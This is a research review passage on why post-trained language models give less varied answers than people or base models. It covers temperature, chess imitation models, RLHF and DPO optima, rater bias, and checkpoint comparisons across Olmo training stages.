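The lowest temperature improved the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the theory that a low temperature mainly prevents occasional blunders. But even with nearly deterministic sampling, the model chose Stockfish's top move less than a third of the time, so a vote among weak players is often wrong by an engine's standards.

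Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at the 1500 cap to a lack of diversity in the data. In positions with more than 100 recorded moves, the entropy of the players' choices fell as the cap rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. The evidence is thin because it rests on three caps, and few middlegame positions recur often enough to measure. The results would look the same if a small model that plays from text alone couldn't get much beyond 1500. A low temperature may also suppress errors that come from the model itself, such as illegal moves.

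Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, avoided some of these uncertainties by simulating the experts. Each of the 100 experts held correct beliefs about a random 20% of a set of fictional facts and randomly chosen false beliefs about the rest. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy was close to the experts'. On a typical fact, about 80 experts were wrong, but their wrong answers were so scattered that the correct answer was still the most common. Abreu and colleagues made the experts' errors independent, and they note that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

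### Chess models that imitate players of a given rating

Maia is a set of nine chess models, each trained on games between Lichess players of similar rating, from 1100 to 1900. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version plays above the level of its training games. They liken the 1100 version to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out. The 1100 version had a Lichess rating of 1487 in blitz (fast) games, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022).

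The true excess may be smaller, because a program's public rating depends partly on who chooses to play it. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) matched each opponent with the Maia version closest to their rating. Maia performed at 1251 against 1100-rated players.

The same study tested Allie, a single model that takes as input the player rating it should imitate. One version sampled at a temperature of 1 and imitated players at its opponent's level. Another always played the most likely move and imitated 2500-rated players against every opponent.

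| Performance rating | Against 1100-rated players | Against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|
| Allie, sampling at T = 1 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, likeliest move | 1799 | 2260 |

Choosing the likeliest move explains only part of the 665-point gap against weak players, because the two versions were also imitating very different people. Against 2500-rated players, both versions imitated players of about the same strength, and choosing the likeliest move added only 124 points. That still left Allie 240 points below the players it imitated. A version that also searched through possible continuations reached 2528, so averaging away slips did not replace the calculation that strong play requires.

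Sampling at a temperature of 1 can reproduce human error rates closely if the model has the right information. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained one model with the players' clock times and another without them. In positions where players had less than 5% of their starting time left, people blundered 11.6% of the time and the model with clock times blundered 11.4% of the time. The model without clock times blundered only 9.5% of the time, because it had to average over hurried and unhurried players. Its moves were too strong when time was short and too weak when there was plenty, so no single temperature would correct it.

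Many human mistakes, including ones typical of beginners, remain even when a model always plays its likeliest move. Anderson and colleagues found that even when a player made a terrible blunder, Maia predicted that exact move more than 25% of the time. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions in which a later version, Maia-2, ranks a blunder first at its lowest skill setting and the best move first at higher settings. They selected the positions for this property, so the number doesn't show how common shared blunders are.

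The usual test of human likeness in chess doesn't show whether a model varies less than people do. It measures how often the model's most likely move matches the one a person played. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 57.1% for Maia-3. This test rewards predicting the most popular move rather than the whole distribution of human moves. If people choose one move 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, a model that always picks the first matches them 60% of the time, while one that samples with the human probabilities matches them only 52% of the time.

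### Hyper-accurate estimates

If low temperature makes a model answer more like a group than like one person, it might also explain why simulated people sometimes know more than real people do. Aher and colleagues put ten general-knowledge questions to 1,500 simulated participants, who differed only in title and surname. In the prompts, they wrote that participants could not look anything up and should guess if unsure. They had answers from 52 real people for five of the questions.

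The table shows the median answer to each of those questions, with the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the answers) in brackets. Davinci is a GPT-3 base model, and text-davinci-003 is a later model with post-training.

| Question | Correct answer | People | Davinci | Text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
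| 100 °C in Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a Martian year | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also had ranges of zero on all ten questions, and their medians were correct or very close. Aher and colleagues call this the hyper-accuracy distortion. Digital twins can also be more rational than the people they copy.

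Low temperature can't be the cause, because the team sampled at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. A vote among the 52 people wouldn't necessarily produce these answers either. It might for aluminium, if the few who knew the figure agreed while everyone else's guesses scattered. But the median answer for the Martian year is exactly the length of Earth's year, which suggests a shared error that a vote would preserve.

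A different kind of averaging may contribute. Most people who write about the melting point of aluminium know it or have looked it up, so the correct figure probably dominates the training text even though most people couldn't give it. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can outperform its sources in this way when experts write more about what they know. If this were the whole explanation, the base model should have been nearly as accurate, but its answers were more widely spread than people's on three of the five questions.

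Post-training is therefore the more likely main cause, and the one Aher and colleagues suspect. Their comparison can't establish this, because OpenAI had not published the details of the models, which may also have differed in size and training data. Lost spread also doesn't always come with accuracy. One smaller model in the series gave inaccurate answers that varied little, with a median of 6 bones and an interquartile range of 1. The newest model tested was GPT-4, so the results are weak evidence about current post-training.

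### Why a higher temperature doesn't restore the spread

Raising the temperature does little once nearly all the probability is on one answer. If the logits of the top two answers differ by g nats, the odds between them at temperature T are e^(g/T) to 1, so a 70/30 split requires T = g / ln(7/3). *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found gaps of more than 14 nats in GPT-4o, for which that split would require a temperature of about 17. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, at which the second answer would still appear less than once in 1,000 draws.

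Removing the limit would not solve the problem, because a researcher would have to know how people divide on each question before choosing the temperature. With the same gap of 14 nats, a 95/5 split requires a temperature of 4.8 and a 55/45 split requires about 70. Temperature also never changes the order of the answers, so no setting can correct a model that favours the wrong one.

High temperatures also make nonsense more likely. Suppose a model gives 98% of its probability to a common answer, gives 1% to a rare but sensible one, and spreads the last 1% evenly over 10,000 tokens that make no sense in context.

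| Temperature | Common answer | Rare answer | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 48.5% | 2.3% | 49.2% |
| 2 | 8.9% | 0.9% | 90.2% |

The rare answer is slightly less likely at T = 2 than at T = 1, because the nonsensical tokens gain far more probability from the flattening.

Truncating before raising the temperature can help. In this example, p = 0.99 keeps only the two sensible answers, and T = 2 then splits the probability between them 91/9. But p = 0.95 would also remove the rare answer, and the right cutoff changes from one position in a text to the next, depending on where the sensible answers end.

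## Why preference training concentrates answers

The loss in imitation training is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often people give each answer. At the optimum of preference training, however, a small difference in score between two answers can turn a nearly even split into near unanimity. That could explain the very large gaps between some tuned models' top two answers, which changing the temperature can't undo.

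### How rewards change the probabilities

In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer y a score r(y). Training then adjusts the language model's distribution π to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀).

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for departing from π₀, the model's distribution before preference training. π₀ usually comes from a model that has already been through SFT, but the examples here treat it as the base model's distribution. β is the inverse of the penalty's strength, so a high β means a weak penalty. Many papers instead use β for the strength itself.

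To find the optimum, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(β r(y)) over all answers. Substituting this into the objective gives (ln Z)/β − KL(π‖π*)/β. Only the second part depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best possible model therefore multiplies each base probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. DPO has the same optimum.

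Training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(β × the difference in their rewards). The table applies this to a base model that splits 60/40 between two answers whose rewards differ by 0.1.

| β | Split if the common answer scores higher | R | Split if the rarer answer scores higher | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60/40 | 1 | 60/40 | 1 |
| 1 | 62/38 | 1.02 | 58/42 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 80/20 | 1.31 | 36/64 | 1.04 |
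| 50 | 99.6/0.4 | 1.91 | 1/99 | 1.89 |

When the rarer answer scores higher, a moderate β increases the spread, and at β ≈ 4 the two answers are equally likely. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) simulated a case where one answer had a reward of 0.75 and another had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times less likely under the starting model. The formula predicts that the second answer becomes more likely than the first at β = 7.6, and in the simulation this happened between 6.7 and 10.

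Past the crossover, a weaker penalty only concentrates the answers further. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a common penalty strength, which corresponds to β = 1,000. At that strength, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by about 10⁴³, and a difference of 0.001 turns a 60/40 split into 80/20. These figures depend on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

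### What the penalty preserves

With any finite β, the optimum gives some probability to every answer the base model could have given. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But the proof only rules out a probability of exactly zero, so an answer can still be so unlikely, at odds of 10⁴³ to 1 against, that no user will ever see it.

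The penalty preserves variation better among answers with equal rewards, which keep their base-model odds relative to each other at any β, so a 60/40 split stays 60/40. Ties are common in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where every correct answer typically earns a reward of 1. GX-Chen and colleagues treat these preserved odds as a cause of collapse, because a correct answer that was rare in the base model stays rare relative to other correct answers. Their criticism is fair if the aim is to find many different solutions, but a model meant to reproduce how much people vary should keep the base odds.

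Real training can miss this optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, equally for answering "1" or "2". They ran ordinary training with several penalty strengths and random seeds, and all but one run eventually produced only one of the two numbers. Most settled on "1", which the base model already favoured. If the base model favoured "1" very strongly, that could explain those runs, but not any that settled on "2".

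Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on the course of training. Let pᵢ be the probability of answer i, and let aᵢ be its advantage, which is its reward minus the model's current average reward. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, then

d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

A model produces its common answers more often during training, so those answers receive more of the updates. If two answers have the same positive advantage, training widens the more common one's lead.

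Suppose a model gives 30% probability to one correct answer, 20% to another and 50% to a wrong one, and only correct answers earn a reward. Under the equation, the split between the correct answers moves from 60/40 to 83/17 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, and to 93/7 by the time it reaches 0.1%. The drift slows because the correct answers' advantage shrinks as the wrong answer disappears. Collapse is therefore more gradual with tied rewards than the exponential divergence that Sinha and colleagues describe.

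Their equation also leaves out the penalty, which pulls the model back towards the base odds. With exact updates and enough time, this pull would overcome the drift, but it can be very weak. In the example, when the split has reached 83/17, the drift is about 18 times as strong as the pull from a penalty of strength 0.001. Training that stops around then would leave the model's answers more concentrated than the formula for the optimum predicts.

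Sinha and colleagues also trained a program to move around a grid where four separate regions earned the same top reward. Under a standard algorithm, the program concentrated on one region, even when varied behaviour earned a bonus. When they divided each reward by how often the program reached that outcome, the program covered all four regions, which supports their explanation for the concentration.

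According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often removed the penalty to improve learning. Without it, every way of dividing probability among the top-scoring answers is equally good, so chance during training determines which answers the model keeps giving.

### Does reverse KL cause the collapse?

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and many researchers blame mode collapse on the order that reinforcement learning uses. Imitation training minimises forward KL, KL(target‖π), where π is the model's distribution. Preference training minimises reverse KL, KL(π‖target), which weights each error by the model's own probability. If the target gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, a model that always gives the more common answer has an infinite forward KL but a reverse KL of only 0.51 nats. This is why researchers say reverse KL "seeks modes".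 *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) both attribute lost diversity to this property.

This explanation is incomplete, as the derivation above shows. Preference training does minimise a reverse KL, but the target is π*, and the KL reaches zero only when the model matches π* exactly. If π* splits 80/20 between two answers, a model flexible enough to represent that split minimises the KL by keeping both. If the split is 99.6/0.4, even a perfect fit will look collapsed, whether the KL is forward or reverse. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed in simulations that forward and reverse KL penalties can both lead to distributions with several peaks, depending on the penalty's strength.

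They conclude that the direction of the KL penalty matters less than its strength, the rewards and the base probabilities. The direction still makes a noticeable difference. With a forward-KL penalty, the best probability for each answer is π₀(y) / (β(Λ − r(y))), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The table compares the two penalties when the common answer scores 0.1 higher.

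| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80/20 | 77/23 |
| 50 | 99.6/0.4 | 93/7 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9/0.1 | 99.6/0.4 |

Both penalties allow collapse, but the forward version needs β to be about 20 times as high to reach 99.6/0.4.

Mode-seeking may also matter when a model can't represent π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a weak penalty then favours collapsed models, because as the penalty weakens, any gain in the share of valid answers eventually outweighs closeness to the base model. Real networks use one set of weights for every prompt, so they may be unable to represent π*, especially for long answers. Even then, minimising reverse KL doesn't always pick a single peak. When *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) used it to fit one bell curve to a two-peaked distribution, the curve spread across both peaks.

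### Raters prefer typical text

Rewards that differ between equally good answers can come from the raters themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favour familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π₀(y),

plus noise, where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and ln π₀(y) measures how typical it is for a base model.

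The estimate of α used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and the test was whether the more typical one also received the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B Base measured typicality and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 Base did. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in typicality to one above it raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

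The estimate may partly reflect real differences in quality. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a clearer answer may also be more typical. In a broader check, Zhang and colleagues tested five base models on four preference datasets and found that the models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs. That test did not hold correctness constant, and some of the labels came from GPT-4 rather than people.

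Substituting the biased reward into the formula for π* makes an answer's probability proportional to its base probability raised to the power 1 + αβ, multiplied by exp(β × r_true). Among equally useful answers, this is the same as sampling from the base model at a temperature of 1/(1 + αβ). Without the bias, the penalty would keep these answers in their base proportions. If α = 0.57 and β = 10, the power is 6.7 and a 60/40 split becomes 94/6.

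That calculation overstates the effect on long answers because the regression in *Verbalized Sampling* used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the corresponding power is 1 + αβ/200. At β = 10 this is only 1.03, which barely changes a 60/40 split. At β = 1,000 it is 3.85, and the split becomes 83/17. The measured bias could therefore plausibly cause collapse in short answers or under weak penalties, but it can't account for strong collapse in long answers when the penalty is substantial. The paper also proposes a prompting remedy, called verbalized sampling.

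### Pooling raters who disagree

Most preference training fits a single reward to comparisons from many people, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the odds that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at exp(r(A) − r(B)). If a share s of raters prefers A, the best-fitting reward difference is ln(s/(1 − s)). Preference training then multiplies the base odds of A over B by (s/(1 − s))^β.

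The table shows how often the optimum gives answer A when the base model starts with an even split.

| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split only because it started out even. If the base model has a 60/40 split and 60% of raters prefer the more common answer, the trained model's split is 69/31, because the same majority is counted twice, once in the training text and once in the ratings.

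The fitted reward also doesn't separate disagreement between raters from inconsistency within each rater. If 60% of raters always choose A, the reward difference is the same as if every rater chose A 60% of the time. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or what standard they are applying.

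When the data covers all pairs of answers equally, the reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another one. This count reflects how many people prefer an answer but not how strongly. Suppose 80% of raters would gain 1 unit of benefit from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 20% would gain 10 units from B and nothing from A. The average benefit is 0.8 for A and 2 for B, yet the reward model scores A higher.

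Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Preference training then makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is a small improvement for the majority but a serious loss for students who need the money.

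With more than two answers, the winner can depend on which other answers the developer included. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 55 to 45, but B also beats C every time, so B wins 72.5% of its comparisons on average, while A wins 55%. Including C therefore makes B the top-scoring answer, and training with a weak penalty would concentrate the model on B, even though most raters prefer A to B. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) also argue that a single reward model is inadequate for diverse preferences. *Verbalized Sampling* cites their work among earlier explanations of mode collapse.

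### What happens when training favours one side

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can be narrow. In default collapse, the model gives one side's answer by default but can still give the other side's when told to. In steerability loss, it can't take the other side at all. Steerability loss is a bigger problem for silicon samples, because a persona prompt can't restore differences between people if the model gives the same answer for every persona.

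The study used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism and comfort with uncertainty versus a preference for structure. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or keep the itinerary flexible. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students reviewed them.

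For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model towards each of the two opposing values, or poles, making 12 copies in all. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They held back every question about work and family for testing, plus a third of the rest.

Default collapse appeared with all three training methods and on both poles of every dimension, even where the model had leaned the other way before training. SFT models favoured the trained pole on nearly all test questions well before finishing one pass through the data. The training objectives imply this result, because every SFT label and every DPO pair favoured the trained pole. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a unanimous preference implies an infinite reward difference, so the other pole would have zero probability at the DPO optimum for any finite β.

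Dierking and colleagues counted how often the trained pole's answer was the more likely one. This doesn't directly measure spread, because a model that split 51/49 on every question would score the same as one that split 99/1.

More surprisingly, training also made the models less steerable. The team described one pole as a principle for making decisions and told the model to follow it, then did the same with the opposite pole. A question counted as steerable only if the model favoured the requested answer both times. The original models did well on this test. With more training, or a weaker penalty in DPO and RLHF, they increasingly chose the trained answer regardless of the instruction. Steerability also declined on the work and family questions, which the training data did not cover.

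Dierking and colleagues added a recognition test to find out whether the models were refusing the instruction or failing to understand it. They described one of the two opposing views and asked the model which of the two answers expressed it, without asking the model to adopt that view. Recognition usually declined along with steerability, and steering rarely worked on questions where a model failed the recognition test. On a smaller set of questions, the model identified the right answer but still didn't give it when told to, which is consistent with refusal.

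The team then took the final SFT versions of Llama-3.1, whose recognition and steerability were both close to zero, and fine-tuned them on correctly answered recognition questions about both poles. After a small number of updates, both scores rose above 90% on the test questions, while the models largely kept their trained defaults. This suggests that the models still had knowledge of the other pole after the earlier training but had trouble using it. The recovery doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability, because the two kinds of prompt had similar wording and practice on one may have carried over to the other.

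Part of the multiple-choice decline may come from a mismatch between training and testing. Most of the training scored the full text of each answer, while the tests compared the probabilities of the letters A and B. The original Llama model gave those letters 91% to 95% of its next-token probability. After RLHF, their share was below 40% in most set-ups, and after SFT it was close to zero for three of the 12 copies. In those cases, the test compared the probabilities of letters that the model would seldom produce.

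Answers in the models' own words avoid this problem. In these answers the default also moved towards the trained pole, but steerability lasted longer. Some models that no longer chose the other side's option could still argue for it when asked to write freely, though this ability also declined with further training. A model can therefore appear to have lost a point of view on a multiple-choice test before the loss shows in its writing.

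Dierking and colleagues trained the models towards one value at a time, whereas commercial post-training combines many goals, so their results don't show how much steerability released models have lost. They ran each configuration only once. They also propose stance-distribution matching, which adds a target mix of viewpoints to the training objective.

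## Which training stages lose the spread

To find out where a model loses its spread, researchers compare checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. Most companies release only the finished model, so nearly all of this evidence comes from open models, many of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

In an early comparison, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF made a model's answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) point out in *I've Seen How This Goes* that others could not measure these answers again with other methods because Kirk and colleagues did not publish them.

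### Three ways to train Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Apart from the base model, they belong to three lineages:

- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks followed.
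- Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their 2.2 million SFT examples came from more sources, including several GPT models, and contained no reasoning traces.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with different rewards for different versions.

Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times at a temperature of 0.6. The prompts came from 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, programming, story writing and contested moral questions. The main measure was semantic distance, the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers as judged by a separate language model. Three others measured variety in wording, contradictions between answers, and the effective number of dissimilar answers.

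The table shows how much semantic distance each stage removed or added, as a percentage of the base model's.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Instruct row is easy to misread because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, after that model's own SFT, rather than from the base model. The Think model had 38% of the base model's diversity left at that point, and Instruct's SFT on broader data raised the figure to 62%. SFT can therefore either reduce or increase diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger number of sources, but the two datasets also differ in format and content, and SFT may affect a model that has already lost diversity differently from a base model.

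DPO reduced diversity much more in the Instruct model than in the Think model, probably because Think had little diversity left by then. Reinforcement learning had small effects on average but large effects on some individual tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity in the Instruct model.

RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but the training barely changed their answers, so it couldn't have removed much variety. On GSM8K, the base model solved 56% of problems at the first attempt, RL-Zero models solved 50% to 61%, and the finished Think model solved 93%. In automated comparisons, RL-Zero's stories beat the base model's only about half the time. Diversity also varied with the type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and those rewarded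 for working code kept 88%.

The four measures didn't always agree. On story prompts, the Think model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so its stories became more alike in meaning even as their wording became more varied. On a set of contested questions called PRISM, Think's semantic distance fell by 78%, yet its answers on balance still contradicted one another, while Instruct's did not. The contradictions could be real differences of viewpoint or incoherence, and the measure can't distinguish the two.

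Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers are alike because it writes out its reasoning. They inserted an empty reasoning block, which forced the model to answer directly. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on geometry problems, but diversity hardly changed, so the loss of diversity is in the trained weights.

All these percentages are relative to the base model, not to people. Base models can vary more than people do, so some of the lost diversity may have been excess.

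### Fewer errors or fewer ideas

A model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give less varied answers. Suppose a base model attempts a problem 16 times. It solves the problem eight times, using two methods, and makes a different mistake in each of the other eight attempts. After training, it solves the problem all 16 times, using the same two methods equally often. Its answers vary less only because it no longer makes those mistakes.

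Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic distance for all 16 answers and then for the correct ones only, to separate a real loss of diversity from the removal of errors. If diversity falls as much among correct answers as overall, the model has really narrowed, whereas if it falls only overall, training has just removed errors.

| Task | Share of the fall that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
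| Instructions with checkable format rules (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The figures for programs are probably too low, because the measure is better suited to prose than to code. A direct comparison of program structure gave a difference score of 0.53 for the Think model's correct HumanEval programs and 0.89 for correct MBPP programs from the base and RL-Zero models. Because the two scores come from different benchmarks, the gap is only a rough indication.

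Losing diversity among correct answers makes majority voting less effective. Two of the models, RL-Zero trained on mathematics and Think with its reasoning switched off, each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as diverse as Think's. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised RL-Zero's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7. On TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions, voting made every model do worse.

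The distinction matters less for a model meant to stand in for people. People make mistakes, so a model that has lost only its errors has still lost part of the human distribution.

### The earlier OLMo-2 models

Tests on OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, also show losses at SFT and DPO, but they differ on which loss is larger. Khoriaty and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from each stage of the 7-billion-parameter version. They then showed the answers one after another to a different base model and measured how hard it was to predict the tenth from the first nine. If the answers repeat each other, the tenth should be easy to predict. Random gibberish would also be hard to predict, so they multiplied the result by a measure of how plausible each answer was on its own.

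On 150 everyday requests, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. SFT accounted for about three quarters of the total fall. On a second set, of 39 prompts chosen to invite varied answers, it accounted for a little under two thirds.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured spread by the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, SFT cut it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO made the larger cut, 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. The stage that removes the most spread can therefore depend on model size, even in the same pipeline, and conclusions from 7-billion-parameter models may not carry over to much larger ones.

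### Drawing from a stated distribution

Open-ended prompts have no known correct spread. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by stating a target in the prompt, such as answering A 70% of the time and B 30%. They sent each prompt 200 times and measured the total variation distance (TV) between the answers and the target. With 200 draws, even a perfect sampler would have an average TV of about 0.04 on their five targets by chance.

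GPT-4o failed badly on a first set of targets, giving a single answer in at least 98% of calls. When the team swapped the 70% and the 30%, its answer switched from A to B, so it was evidently using the instruction, but only to pick the most likely option. That option's log-probability exceeded the runner-up's by 3.75 to more than 16 nats, so no permitted temperature could correct the worst cases.

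In open models, the failure grew with post-training. The average TV rose from 0.19 to 0.34 between the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral's developers describe its post-training as SFT without RLHF, so preference training isn't necessary for the effect. All three base models already missed both uneven five-option targets by a wide margin.

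The OLMo-2 results are again separated by training stage. In the table, a lower diversity score and a higher TV are both worse.

| | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score (Khoriaty and colleagues) | 0.481 | 0.329 | 0.286 | 0.281 |
| TV from stated targets (Jang and colleagues) | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |

By the second measure, SFT and DPO contributed about equally to the total rise, and reinforcement learning accounted for 15% of it. A stage that seems to have little effect on how varied the answers are can therefore still seriously reduce the model's ability to produce a particular distribution.

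Even a long period of extra training on text prediction evidently leaves the ability intact, at least when the text is code. Jang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which started from the same base as the Qwen model above and learned from trillions more tokens, mostly not instructions. Its average TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base's 0.203.

They also varied the amount of tuning. Subtracting a base model's weights from the tuned model's gives the change that tuning made, and scaling that change before adding it back produces a model with less or more tuning. For Qwen2.5, with the prompt held fixed, TV was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125%. The probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 with none to 0.95 at the top of the range, so the growing error came from putting too much probability on one answer. Full tuning gave a TV of 0.540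 in the ordinary comparison but only 0.459 here, so the usual chat format may explain part of the gap.

### Picking a number

A sample of 200 answers is too small to estimate small probabilities accurately. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, instead asked models for a random whole number from 1 to N and computed each number's probability by adding up the probabilities of the token sequences that spell it. Each sequence's probability includes the probability that the model stops there, because otherwise part of the probability of "17" would count towards "1".

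In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models that gave usable answers, the tuned model's answers were further from uniform. The table shows the total variation distance (TV) from uniform for numbers up to 30, which can be at most 0.967.

| | Base | Tuned | Tuned model's favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 14 |
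| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 |

Tuned Gemma-3-4B gives 17 a probability of 0.9996, although its base model did not favor it. Tuning made 17 more likely in ten pairs of base and tuned models but less likely in five. In one of those five, its probability fell from five times what a uniform choice would give to almost zero.

Some patterns were more general. Base models chose the endpoints, 1 and N, between 0.30 and 0.60 times as often as a typical number in between, and tuned models almost never chose them. Tuned models also almost never chose multiples of 10, which make up a tenth of the numbers up to 100, while base models chose them about as often as other numbers. Truncation at top-p 0.95 typically moved the distribution by only 0.035, so the sampling software explains very little of this.

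A uniform distribution is the right target for a random number generator but not for an imitation of people. Ansari cites surveys of 1,770 people in which 28.4% chose 7 when asked for the first digit that came to mind. If 7 was the most popular of the ten digits, the total variation distance (TV) between people's choices and a uniform distribution must lie between 0.18 and 0.60. When models chose numbers from 1 to 10, the median TV from uniform was 0.19 for base models and 0.74 for tuned ones. The tuned models' choices are therefore more concentrated than people's could be, while the base models' may be about right or too uniform. The comparison is loose, since the people chose from 0 to 9 and weren't asked to choose randomly.

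No model in the study had more than 8 billion parameters. The prompts also differed between the base models, which continued a list with two worked examples, and the tuned models, which received a chat request with the start of the answer filled in.

### Predicting how people divide

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tests models against human answers from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. The model predicts the share of people who chose each option. A perfect prediction scores 100, one no better than assuming an even split across the options scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

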